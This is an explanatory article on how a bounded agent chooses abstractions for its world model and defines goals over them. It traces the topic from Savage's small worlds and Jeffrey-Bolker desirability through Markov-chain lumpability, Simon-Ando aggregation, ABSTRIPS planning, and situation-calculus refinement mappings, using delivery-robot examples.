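# Choosing abstractions for a bounded agent's world model and defining goals over them

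## The problem and the basic concepts

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a firm, a robot or, at a stretch, a thermostat. To choose well, an agent needs a model of its environment. An agent is bounded if it has too little memory, computation or data to represent that environment in full, as is true of every agent in practice. Its model therefore has to leave most of the environment out. Since the 1950s, economists, computer scientists and philosophers have studied how a bounded agent should choose what to leave out, and what its goals can mean when they refer only to what the model includes.

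Someone in an office building hands a delivery robot a parcel and tells it to "bring the parcel to the office". The building contains far more particles than the robot has bits of memory, so the robot can't track them all, and it doesn't need to for this errand. The textbook section *Designing Agents* uses this same robot, with a model that consists of rooms, corridors, doors and obstacles and omits distances, wheel slippage, the weight of parcels and "the political situation in Canada".

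Even in this simple case, it is hard to know what to leave out. The robot's width matters at a tight corner but not in the middle of a corridor, so no single list of unimportant details works for the whole building, let alone for every errand.

The word "office" is also ambiguous. In the robot's model it labels one node of a map, but the person who gave the order may have meant a room, a particular desk, or simply that the recipient should end up with the parcel. *Prototypical Applications*, from the same textbook, describes a similar case in which the robot puts coffee on Chris's desk and may not know whether it has delivered coffee to Chris. The textbook treats this as uncertainty about the effects of actions. Some of the difficulty would remain, though, even if the robot knew the position of every cup in the building, because somebody still has to decide whether a cup left on the desk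 while Chris is away counts as delivered.

Now suppose an engineer replaces the map with one made from a laser scan, which consists of ten-centimetre cells that are each either free or occupied. The new map is much better for steering, but it has no rooms. The goal instruction is still in memory, but nothing in the new model corresponds to "office". An agent's ontology is the set of states, objects and variables that its model uses. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of their own environment, calls this kind of mismatch between a goal and the agent's ontology an ontological crisis.

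These are three separate problems. Choosing a good level of detail doesn't determine what "office" refers to, and a robot that has the reference exactly right today can lose it when it switches to a new map.

### States, abstractions and levels

A state is one of the ways the world could be, according to some model. Thirty propositions, each true or false, already give 1,073,741,824 states, as *Agent Design Space* points out, and a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴. The same source describes a thermostat that distinguishes only three states of its environment: cold, comfortable and hot. These leave out almost everything about a house, but they are enough for switching a heater.

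*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) distinguishes the environment state from the agent state. The environment state contains whatever the environment needs to produce the next observation. The agent state is a finite summary of the agent's history, which a bounded agent uses to choose its actions.

An abstraction is a map from a detailed description to a coarser one that sends at least two detailed states to the same coarse state. For example, if the robot's floor has eight cells, with cells 1 to 4 in the corridor and 5 to 8 in the office, then the map φ with φ(1) = … = φ(4) = corridor and φ(5) = … = φ(8) = office is an abstraction with two blocks. Cells and rooms are two levels of description of the same floor. Levels are only partially ordered. The room map is coarser than the cell map, but a map that groups cells by whether the floor is slippery may be neither finer nor coarser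 than the room map.

### Counting what an abstraction keeps

Information theory measures this loss in bits. The entropy of a random variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average number of bits that the best code needs to record its value. If the robot is equally likely to be in any of the eight cells, its position carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits and its room carries 1 bit. φ discards the other 2 bits, which give the position within the room.

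Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable provides about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy left in X after Y becomes known. Cell and room share 1 bit. A sensor that reports the right room three times in four shares only 0.19 bits with the true room.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how many extra bits a code uses on average when it is designed for the wrong probabilities. Suppose four rooms have true probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The best code uses 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits for them, or 1.75 on average. A code designed for four equally likely rooms uses 2 bits for each, so the divergence is 0.25 bits per record. In general D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)], where p is the true distribution and q is the believed one. The divergence is infinite if q gives probability zero to something that happens, so wrongly ruling out one outcome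 can add more bits than any amount of vagueness. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) defines mutual information in terms of this divergence, as the number of extra bits used when two related variables are treated as unrelated. For example, if recording a cell takes 3 bits and recording its room takes 1, recording them separately takes 4 bits. Recording them jointly takes only 3, because the cell determines the room, so their mutual information is 1 bit.

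Models also contain latent variables, which the agent never observes directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose the robot can see from the stairs whether the lights are on in two rooms. Each light is on half the time, and both are on 41% of the time. If the lights were independent, both would be on 25% of the time. A latent variable "working hours" explains the difference. It is true half the time, and each light is on with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.1 when it is false. Given its value, the two lights are independent, so both are on with probability 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41.

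*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) builds its general definition of a world model on this pattern. The model's states link actions to outcomes, and given the present state and action, the past doesn't help predict the next outcome. Many different sets of states can do this for the same stream of outcomes, including one that records the entire history, so observations alone don't determine which latent variables an agent should have.

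### Goals and decisions over time

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome to represent how much the agent prefers it, and the agent ranks uncertain prospects by their average utility. For a delivery robot, "parcel in the office" might have utility 10, "parcel still on the robot" 4 and "parcel lost" 0. A short cut with a 70% chance of delivery and a 30% chance of loss then has an average utility of 7, which is better than the 4 for standing still. If the chance of delivery were only 30%, the average would be 3 and standing still would be better. The function is defined only on outcomes as one particular model describes them, so it assigns no number to a list of ten-centimetre cells. The agent could reuse the old numbers if it had a map from cells to rooms, but obtaining that map is the hard part.

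The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each transition. Given the current state and action, earlier history does not affect what comes next. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards, v(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less.

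Suppose the action "go" takes the robot from the corridor to the office with probability 0.8 and leaves it in the corridor with probability 0.2. Reaching the office gives a reward of 10 and ends the errand, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value of taking "go" in the corridor until the robot arrives is then v = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × v, so v = 8/0.82, or about 9.76.

That calculation used two blocks and ignored the eight cells. Bisimulation gives a strict condition for when this is legitimate. A bisimulation matches states between two models so that matched states look the same and the same actions lead to matched states. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, brought the idea to MDPs by requiring that, for each action, all states in a block have the same probability of moving to each block. Their rewards must also agree if the smaller model is to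 give the right values.

Suppose that "go" leads from cell 1 to cell 5 with probability 0.5 and to cell 6 with probability 0.3, while from cell 2 the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7. Both cells reach the office with total probability 0.8, and if cells 3 and 4 do too, the two-block model is exact. If a sticking door next to cell 4 lowers its total to 0.6, no single number is correct for the two-block model, because the probability now depends on which cell the agent is in, and the model doesn't record that. Even a total of 0.79 would break the condition.

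### The most accurate model and the smallest

A bounded agent can't have a perfect model of its environment, so the obvious advice is to use the most accurate one it can. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) treats the agent as a program running in a finite region of an unbounded computation, such as the grid of Conway's Game of Life. However large the region, the environment has more capacity than the agent, and extra memory can't change that. The reference page *World model* therefore defines a model as a structural match within some allowed error, rather than an exact match, and notes that two models can be wrong in ways that can't be compared.

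That last point is the most serious problem with the advice. Suppose the corridor lights follow one of two patterns each day, equally often, and someone locks the office door one day in ten. The robot can check both facts at the entrance, but it has one memory cell, so it can remember only one of them when it goes upstairs. Remembering the lights reduces its average surprise by 1 bit per day, compared with 0.47 bits for the lock. A robot that chooses what to remember by predictive accuracy will therefore remember the lights, and will drive to the office even on days when the door is locked.

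This problem also occurs outside toy cases. The usual way to fit a model to data is to minimise the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true transition probabilities. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) prove that the best fit by this measure can get the value calculations wrong for the policies and value functions the agent will use, even when another model in the same class gets them exactly right. This can happen because the measure counts errors in all the model's predictions, including those that don't affect these calculations.

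Accuracy also takes time to acquire. Arumugam and Van Roy imagine an environment made of N smaller MDPs that run side by side, in which the nth gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. A standard learning method that aims at the true environment will learn all N, including the ones that give almost no reward. They suggest that an agent could stop after a much smaller number M, since the rest contribute little. Each remaining MDP does contribute little, but their total can be large, because the sum of the bounds 1/n grows slowly but without limit as N increases. If there are a thousand MDPs and all give their maximum reward, the first hundred provide about 5.2 units per step out of a possible 7.5. Where to stop depends on how much lost reward the agent can tolerate and how much time and effort further learning takes.

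Choosing a model by size alone fails, because the smallest model has a single state, "the world", and needs zero bits. It always predicts its own next state correctly, but it is useless for delivering anything. A sensible rule would ask for the smallest model that is still good enough, but the choice then depends on what counts as good enough. Even requiring perfect prediction of outcomes leaves more than one option. Rosas and colleagues show that such a model can be compressed further by allowing quasi-probabilities, numbers that play the part of probabilities but may be negative. This makes the states harder to interpret as ways the world might be. They conclude that no single world model is best on every count.

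### Four standards for an abstraction

An abstraction therefore has to serve some purpose. The later sections cover the four main candidates for that purpose in turn.

One possible standard for an abstraction is that the current block and the action are enough to determine the probabilities of the next block. Dean and Givan's condition is the exact form of this standard. It can't be the only standard, because a model that puts every state in one block meets it.

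An abstraction may preserve good decisions. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, requires that an abstraction keep near-optimal behaviour representable, that an agent can construct it efficiently, and that it reduce the time spent on planning or learning. Preserving good decisions neither implies self-prediction nor follows from it. If "go" is the best action in every corridor cell, the robot can act well by treating the corridor as one block, whether or not the door sticks, though the block won't predict when the parcel arrives. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) requires only that the abstraction suffice for one fixed language-model agent, not for every policy. This allows coarser groupings, but they may not work for other agents.

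A world model must also support interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Seeing a light on in one of the two rooms raises the probability of a light in the other from 0.5 to 0.82. If the robot switches the first light on itself, the probability for the second room stays at 0.5, because pressing a switch doesn't affect whether it is working hours. A model can have every observed frequency right and still get this wrong. *Agent Design Space* makes the same point about medicine, where observation alone doesn't reveal what a treatment does. With abstractions, one intervention can also cover many detailed actions. "Open the office door" covers everything from turning the handle to ramming the lock, and the robot can safely act on the coarse variable only if the consequences that matter are the same for all of these actions.

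Finally, other agents would share the abstraction. Abel opens with the example of a walk in the woods, where it helps to group certain visual patterns into trees and to tell others not to walk into them. The robot needs shared abstractions from the start because someone else stated its goal in words. One robot might divide the building by its walls and another by wireless signal strength. Both might predict and steer equally well, but only the first would have anything in its model that "the office" could refer to.

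## Small worlds and aggregated variables, 1954 to 1966

The American statistician Leonard Savage faced the problem of what to leave out while building a general theory of rational choice. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), an agent chooses between acts, each of which is a function that assigns a consequence to every state of the world. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy seven axioms, she behaves as if she had a probability for each event and a utility for each consequence, and always chose the act with the highest expected utility. An observer could therefore infer the probabilities she assigns to events from the bets she prefers.

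In the theory, a state must describe every relevant aspect of the world, and a consequence covers everything the person could care about. Savage admitted that, taken literally, this means a person has only one decision to make in her whole life, which is how to live. He found the idea stimulating but highly unrealistic. Real people decide whether to buy a car without listing every way their lives might go.

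Savage tried to justify such isolated decisions in a section on small worlds, which *サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)* (園, 2000) goes through paragraph by paragraph. In Savage's example, a man named Jones can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. What each option is worth to Jones depends on how the rest of his life goes, even though the three outcomes look certain. The convertible is fragile, and makes up for it only if he gets his long holiday somewhere warm. He would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill, and he would be glad of either if prices rose sharply. "Owning the convertible" is therefore not a consequence in Savage's strict sense.

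Savage called the full description the grand world and the simplified one a small world. He defined the second in terms of the first:

- A small-world state is a set of grand-world states, and the small-world states together divide up the grand world.
- A small-world consequence is a grand-world act. "Owning the convertible" gives different final results in different grand-world states, just as any other act does.
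- A small-world act assigns a small-world consequence to each small-world state. It corresponds to exactly one grand-world act, and the agent ranks small-world acts as she ranks the grand-world acts that correspond to them.

A small world serves its purpose completely if preferences within it satisfy the seven axioms and the resulting probabilities and utilities agree with those of the grand world. Savage called such a small world a microcosm. A small world that satisfies the axioms but may give different probabilities or utilities is a pseudo-microcosm.

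### A ticket that is worth more in the rain

Suppose rain and sun each have probability 0.5 tomorrow. A museum ticket is worth 3 to the agent if it rains and 1 if it is sunny, so it is worth 2 on average. An analyst who wants to know the agent's beliefs about the weather offers her bets that either win the ticket or win nothing. He treats the ticket as a fixed prize and never asks whether its value depends on the weather.

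The bet "ticket if it rains, otherwise nothing" is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to her. The analyst compares it with a bet that pays the ticket if a wheel of fortune, unconnected with the weather, stops in a marked region. That bet is worth 2 times the region's share of the wheel, so she is indifferent between the two bets when the region covers 75% of the wheel. The analyst concludes that she gives rain a probability of 0.75. He repeats the exercise for sun and gets 0.25. The two numbers add up to 1, so his results look consistent.

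Savage derived the general formula. If h and g are two small-world consequences and h is the better one, the probability that the bets reveal for an event B is

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P is the agent's real probability and E is the expected value in the grand world. With the ticket as h and nothing as g, this gives 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. Savage's own illustration was a unit square in which the small-world states are vertical lines and every prize is a multiple of one function. The ticket is the case in which that function equals 3 on the left half of the square and 1 on the right.

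The analyst can't discover his mistake by offering more tickets. Suppose the agent gets two tickets if it rains and one if it is sunny, and two are worth twice as much as one. The true expected value is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. The analyst, who values a ticket at 2 and uses his own probabilities, gets 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2, which is also 3.5. Savage proved, somewhat to his surprise, that the utilities are right in every pseudo-microcosm, so expected utility ranks all the small-world acts correctly even when the probabilities are wrong. The wrong probability does harm when someone uses it elsewhere. If the analyst advises the agent to pay 6 for a bet that pays 10 in the rain, she will expect to gain 1.5 but will lose 1 on average.

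A different kind of prize may expose the problem. Suppose the analyst adds a cash prize worth 2 in any weather. The agent is indifferent between the cash and the ticket, but she prefers "ticket if it rains", worth 1.5, to "cash if it rains", worth 1. This breaks Savage's third axiom, which requires her to rank two consequences the same way whatever event they depend on. The axiom fails only because the weather affects the values of the two prizes differently. If the cash were also worth three times as much in the rain, the axioms would hold and the analyst would still infer 0.75.

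A pseudo-microcosm is a microcosm exactly when the average difference in value between any two consequences is the same given every small-world event of positive probability. The ticket and nothing differ in value by 3 given rain and by 1 given sun, so the condition fails. It plausibly holds for a lottery with numbers drawn from a drum, since the numbers affect an ordinary person's life only through the rules of the lottery. But Savage could find no way to verify it in general without taking the grand world "much too seriously". He felt that the risk of being misled was remote, but that the lack of a usable test was a reason for caution.

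### Is there a grand world to simplify?

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, and complains that modern Bayesians apply it everywhere. But staying inside a small world does not prevent the ticket problem, since the analyst's world was already very small.

A more basic objection is that the agent may have no grand world from which to derive her small one. Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that people construct small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences they express in them. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is only an argument by analogy, which compares the agent's problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. Only some of these analogies are convincing. The analogy is a bad one for the ticket, because a gambler's stakes are worth the same whichever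 number comes up. Shafer's view fits a bounded agent much better than Savage's does, but she must still judge in each case whether the stakes are stable enough.

Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, also does without the grand world. His agent suspects that her model lacks some distinctions between states, but she isn't aware of what they are, so she hasn't neglected them. She therefore distinguishes between having a consequence and choosing an act that seems to guarantee it. Modica's axioms give each consequence a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how far she trusts her model. Suppose a neutral consequence has value 5 and the factor is 0.8. An act that seems to guarantee something worth 10 is then worth 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 to her, and one that seems to guarantee something worth 0 is worth 1. This caution is sensible, but it wouldn't help her notice that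 the missing distinction is the weather. In later work on growing awareness, Dietrich and others ask how her probabilities and utilities should change once she does notice.

### Desirability without a finest level

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a different theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He gave up the division between states and consequences and attached both probability and utility, which he called desirability, to propositions such as "I have the ticket" and "it rains". If exactly one of B₁, …, Bₙ must be true, then

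Des(A) = Σ P(Bᵢ|A) Des(A and Bᵢ).

The desirability of a coarse proposition is thus the average over its refinements, weighted by their probabilities. For the ticket it is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. If the agent then distinguishes heavy rain, in which the ticket is worth 4, from light rain, in which it is worth 2, and thinks them equally likely, the calculation becomes 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1, which is still 2. The answer doesn't depend on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities, a property philosophers call partition invariance.

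It also means that the agent needs no finest level of description. One of Savage's examples of a consequence was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that the swimmer might get cramp and then might drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. Savage's theory has to stop at some level of detail and treat the utilities there as basic. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent can assign a desirability to the swim directly. This desirability only has to agree with any finer assignments she makes, which have the same status as the coarse one. Savage had come close to part of this in a footnote, where he said it would be more elegant to define a small world by a class of events, without insisting that it have states.

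The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which preferences fit Jeffrey's formula in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). His propositions form an atomless Boolean algebra, which means that an agent can combine them with "not" and "or", and that every proposition that could be true has a strictly stronger one that could also be true. No proposition in the algebra picks out a single complete world, so the algebra cannot have a finest level.

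As Broome presents it, Bolker's theorem requires a complete ranking of the propositions (leaving out the contradiction), a continuity condition and two further axioms. The averaging axiom applies to propositions A and B that can't both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, "A or B" must rank strictly between them, and if she is indifferent between A and B, all three must rank equally. The impartiality axiom concerns a test for equal probability. Take three propositions A, B and C, no two of which can be true together, and suppose the agent is indifferent between A and B but not between either of them and C. If she is also indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", A and B must be equally probable. The axiom requires the test to give the same result whichever such C she uses. Broome concedes that this axiom is hard to motivate without already assuming expected utility, but says that one of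 Savage's axioms has the same defect.

Given these axioms, there is a probability measure P and a second measure V, which can be negative, such that the agent ranks propositions by V(A)/P(A). This quotient is the desirability of A, so V is probability times desirability. Both measures add up over mutually exclusive propositions, and dividing the sum of V by the sum of P gives Jeffrey's weighted average.

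An atomless algebra is infinite, so no bounded agent can store preferences over all of it. But a bounded agent can still apply the averaging formula to the propositions it represents, and add more over time. This is why Abram Demski later turned to this theory to define goals without relying on complete worlds.

### What preferences no longer determine

In Savage's theory, the agent's preferences determine her probabilities completely and her utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. In Bolker's theory they determine less, because if a desirability function Des represents her preferences, so does (a Des + b)/(c Des + d) for suitable constants a, b, c and d, provided the probabilities change to match.

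The ticket example shows how much this can matter. It covers only propositions compatible with the agent's having the ticket, and assumes that their desirabilities all lie between 1 and 3. Multiplying the probability of each proposition by half its desirability, and replacing each desirability u by 4 − 3/u, raises the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.75. The ticket is still worth 3 in the rain and 1 in the sun, but its overall desirability rises from 2 to 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5. Since 4 − 3/u increases with u, the ranking of the propositions stays the same, and the averaging formula still holds. The agent's preferences between these propositions are therefore consistent with her giving rain a probability of either 0.5 or 0.75, so the analyst's wrong answer is again one of several that fit the evidence.

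The looseness arises because Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions only with the probabilities they actually have for her, a restriction Jeffrey regarded as the theory's main advantage. Savage's agent has to rank every function from states to consequences, including "fine weather if this coin lands heads", although no coin can affect the weather. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* gives the example of a coin flip that controls whether there is a nuclear attack. These impossible acts provide the extra comparisons that fix the numbers in Savage's theory. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent's preferences determine the probabilities only if desirability has no upper and no lower bound. Otherwise, she has to report her beliefs separately.

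Desirability can also be a poor guide to action. Broome describes two very similar people who each choose whether to be nice or nasty. They get 5 each if both are nice and 1 each if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, that person gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose each thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the other will make the same choice. Being nice then has desirability 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and being nasty has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet each person does better by being nasty, by 2 if the other is nice and by 1 if the other is nasty, and being nice has no effect on the other's choice. Broome concludes that the theory may fail as an account of what to do but works as an account of how good it would be for something to be true. An agent that wants to value coarse propositions needs an account of how good they would be if true, but it can't always use the same numbers to choose its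 actions.

Causal decision theories avoid this mistake by considering only what an action would bring about, but some of them lose partition invariance as a result. *Decision theory and partition dependence*, a question on the forum LessWrong, contrasts the theories of David Lewis and Jordan Howard Sobel, which must specify an adequate partition, with James Joyce's, which works with any. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, a chapter first published in 1999, Joyce (2009) credits Jeffrey with "a neat solution to the problem of small worlds". Jeffrey's solution is a good reply to Savage's difficulty because an agent who values the ticket by averaging never has to pretend that it is a fixed prize, and her coarse and fine calculations agree.

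Jeffrey's formula is a weaker reply to Shafer. The two calculations agree only if they use a single coherent set of probabilities and desirabilities. An agent who has never thought about the weather may have guessed that the ticket is worth 2.6. Once she does think about it, the formula requires her to change something, but it doesn't determine whether she should revise the first number or the new ones.

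### When a coarse variable has its own dynamics

Jeffrey's formula gives the value of a coarse proposition, but an agent that plans ahead also needs to know whether the current values of its coarse variables are enough to predict their future values. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave an exact condition for this in their textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960). A Markov chain is an MDP without actions or rewards. Kemeny and Snell call a chain lumpable with respect to a grouping of its states if all states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each other group. The grouped process is then a Markov chain, whatever the starting probabilities. Dean and Givan later applied the same condition to each action of an MDP.

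Suppose a chain has states 1, 2 and 3, and we merge states 2 and 3 into a group M. State 1 moves to each of the other two with probability 0.2, so it moves to M with probability 0.4. If states 2 and 3 both move to state 1 with probability 0.3, the chain is lumpable, because M then moves to state 1 with probability 0.3 however the chain moves inside M. The two-state version is enough to calculate that the chain spends 3/7 of its time in state 1 in the long run.

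Now suppose that the chain moves from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.3 and from state 3 to state 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise stays where it is. When the chain has just entered M, it is equally likely to be in either state, so it leaves with probability 0.4. If it is still in M one step later, it is more likely to be in state 2, because it leaves state 3 more often. The chance of leaving falls to about 0.383, then to 0.368, and eventually approaches 0.3. An agent that records only "M" can't predict this change, because the chance of leaving depends on how long the chain has been in M.

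Kemeny and Snell also describe a weaker property, in which the grouped process is a Markov chain for some starting probabilities but not for all. For example, the exit probabilities could stay at 0.3 and 0.5 while the chain moves to state 2 or 3 with equal probability whenever it remains in M. If it starts in state 1, the two states of M are always equally likely, and the chance of leaving is 0.4 at every step. If it starts in state 3, the chance of leaving on the first step is 0.5, so the coarse model is wrong. A grouping can therefore give an agent accurate predictions for a long time and then fail when something puts the system into an unusual state.

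### Variables that work on one time scale

Exact lumpability is rare. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), the economists Herbert Simon and Albert Ando studied an approximate alternative. They called a system nearly decomposable if it is made of blocks with strong internal links and weak links to one another. In matrix form, the dynamics are P* + εC, where P* contains only the links within blocks, C contains the corrections for links between blocks, and ε is small.

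Simon and Ando proved that if ε is small enough, each block in such a system approaches its own internal equilibrium in the short run, almost as if the others didn't exist. In the long run, the blocks affect one another, but the proportions inside each block stay close to that equilibrium, so one aggregate variable per block is enough to describe the system.

They illustrated this with heat in a building that has thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within each room. Suppose four offices stand in a row, with A and B in one room and C and D in the next. Each hour, heat flow across a partition changes the temperature on each side by 40% of the difference, and heat flow across the wall between B and C changes it by 2%. No heat escapes from the building. The last column below comes from a simplified model with one temperature for each room.

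| Hour | A | B | C | D | Gap between room averages | Gap in the simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 26.0 | 24.0 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 10.00 | 9.80 |
| 2 | 25.2 | 24.6 | 15.4 | 14.8 | 9.84 | 9.60 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 24.7 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 9.65 | 9.41 |

For the first hour, the simplified model wrongly predicts that heat will cross the wall, because the room averages differ. The offices on either side of the wall are both at 20 degrees, so no heat crosses. After three hours, the offices within each room differ by only 0.3 degrees. From then on, the gap between the rooms shrinks by about 1.95% an hour, compared with 2% in the simplified model, and takes about 35 hours to halve. After several days, all four offices are close to 20 degrees and a single temperature describes the whole building. An agent deciding whether to work in office A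 this morning needs the individual office temperatures, while one planning tomorrow's heating can use the room averages.

The same reasoning can justify treating M as approximately one state in the chain that failed Kemeny and Snell's test, if the chain rarely leaves M. Suppose states 2 and 3 move to state 1 with probabilities 0.003 and 0.005 instead of 0.3 and 0.5, and the chain switches between them about half the time. The exit probabilities still differ, so the chain isn't lumpable. But it mixes inside M long before it is likely to leave, and after the first step or so its chance of leaving at each step is close to 0.004, whichever state it started in.

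## Goals in abstract planning models, 1974 to 2025

Jeffrey's theory assigns a number to a coarse proposition such as "the parcel is in the office". Researchers in automated planning ask which actions will make such a proposition true. They describe a problem by its initial facts, the available actions and a goal, which is a logical formula. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when the agent takes it and the goal holds at the end. If the goal is In(parcel, office) and not Open(door), any state with the parcel in the office and the door closed satisfies it, whatever else is true. Unlike the rewards of an MDP, such a goal is either met or not.

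Searching for a plan soon becomes expensive. With three choices at each step, there are 3¹² = 531,441 candidate plans of 12 steps.

In *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces*, Sacerdoti (1974) reduced the search by ignoring some preconditions at first. His program ABSTRIPS, a modification of the earlier planner STRIPS, ranks preconditions by importance. For example, a robot might be able to go through a doorway only if the doorway connects the two rooms, the door is open, and the robot is next to the door. ABSTRIPS first plans with only the most important precondition, which gives a sequence of rooms. It then restores the second precondition and adds steps to open any closed doors. Finally, it restores the third and adds steps to bring the robot up to each door.

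The user gives ABSTRIPS a rough ranking of preconditions by importance, which the program then adjusts. It treats a precondition as a detail if a short plan can make it true once the more important ones hold. No action can move a doorway, so a precondition about a doorway's location gets the highest rank. All the abstraction levels use the same vocabulary, so the goal formula doesn't need to be translated between them.

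### What the saving depends on

Suppose the 12-step plan consists of four abstract steps, each made up of three concrete steps. The planner has at most 3⁴ = 81 abstract plans to consider, and then 3³ = 27 ways to refine each of the four steps. That makes 81 + 4 × 27 = 189 candidates, about 2,800 times fewer than before.

This calculation assumes that the planner never has to abandon an abstract plan. Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang called this condition the downward refinement property. When it holds, the planner can refine every abstract solution to a solvable problem into a concrete one without returning to the abstract level. The calculation also assumes that the planner can refine each step independently.

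If only some abstract plans can be refined, but the planner can still test their steps separately, trying all 81 plans takes at most 81 + 81 × 108 = 8,829 candidates. But if the way the planner refines one step can rule out a later one, it may have to try all 27⁴ = 531,441 combinations before it can reject a single abstract plan. That is as much work as the original search, and the planner may have to reject many plans.

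*An analysis of ABSTRIPS* finds that Sacerdoti's method implicitly assumes that the preconditions it treats as details are independent, and that it can slow the planner down when they aren't. For example, suppose a robot with one gripper has to take a parcel through an office door that a spring pulls shut. The robot can hold the door open, and it can hold the parcel, so each precondition looks like a detail. But it can't do both at once, so it can't carry out the abstract plan.

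### Two theories and a mapping

An abstraction that introduces coarser terms can also lead to false conclusions. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, give an example from earlier work on theorem proving. It has one rule that Japanese cars are reliable and another that European cars are fast. If both kinds of car are replaced with "foreign car", it follows that European cars are reliable. A goal stated in terms of foreign cars could then seem achievable when it isn't.

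Their own framework, first published in 2017 as *Abstraction in Situation Calculus Action Theories*, prevents this by relating two separate theories of the same agent. Both use the situation calculus, a logical language in which a situation is a possible history of actions and a fluent is a fact that can change from one situation to the next. Each theory specifies the initial facts, exactly when each action is possible, and exactly when each fluent is true after an action. A theory may leave some facts open, so it can have several models, each of which settles all of them. A plan is certain to achieve a goal only if it works in every model.

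A refinement mapping m connects the two theories. It assigns each high-level action a program of low-level actions, which may contain tests, loops and choices for the agent to make. It also assigns each high-level fluent a formula in low-level terms. We translate a goal φ into m(φ) by replacing every fluent in φ with its formula.

In the main example, an agent has to take a shipment from a warehouse to a café, and a mapping links a high-level theory of the task to a low-level one. In the high-level theory, route A goes from the warehouse to a junction, L2, and routes B and C go from there to the café. Priority shipments can't use route B. The low-level theory has individual roads, one of them closed, and rules out any road to location L3 if the weather is bad or the shipment is express.

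| High level | Low level |
|---|---|
| Take route A | Take a road to L1, then a road to L2 |
| Take route B | Take a road to L3, then a road to the café |
| Take route C | Take a road to L4, then a road to the café |
| Deliver | Unload, then get a signature |
| Delivered | Unloaded and signed for |
| Priority | Bad weather or an express shipment |

The mapping settles questions like the one about the coffee on Chris's desk. Under this mapping, a shipment that the agent leaves at the café without a signature doesn't count as delivered.

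A bisimulation relative to m pairs the situations of a high-level model with those of a low-level model, starting with the two initial situations. Each pair must meet three conditions:

- Every high-level fluent has the same truth value as its low-level formula.
- If a high-level action is possible, its program can run to completion in such a way that the two resulting situations also form a pair.
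- If the program can run to completion, the high-level action is possible, and every situation in which the program can end forms a pair with the result of that action.

The high-level theory is a sound abstraction if every low-level model has a bisimilar high-level model. It is a complete abstraction if every high-level model has a bisimilar low-level model.

### Which conclusions pass between levels

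Soundness and completeness support inferences in opposite directions between the high and low levels. In the table below, a plan "certainly works" if it achieves the goal in every model and "may work" if it does so in at least one. At the low level, a plan works in a model if the agent can run its programs in some way that makes m(φ) true.

| Conclusion | If the abstraction is sound | If it is complete |
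|---|---|---|
| The plan certainly works | Passes down | Passes up |
| The plan may work | Passes up | Passes down |

To prove the first entry, suppose a plan works in every high-level model, and take any low-level model. By soundness, some high-level model is bisimilar to it. The plan works in that high-level model, so its programs can achieve the translated goal in the low-level one.

In the example, the high-level plan "take route A, take route C, deliver" certainly achieves Delivered. The abstraction is sound, so a low-level plan must exist. That plan is to drive two roads to L2 and two more to the café, unload, and get a signature.

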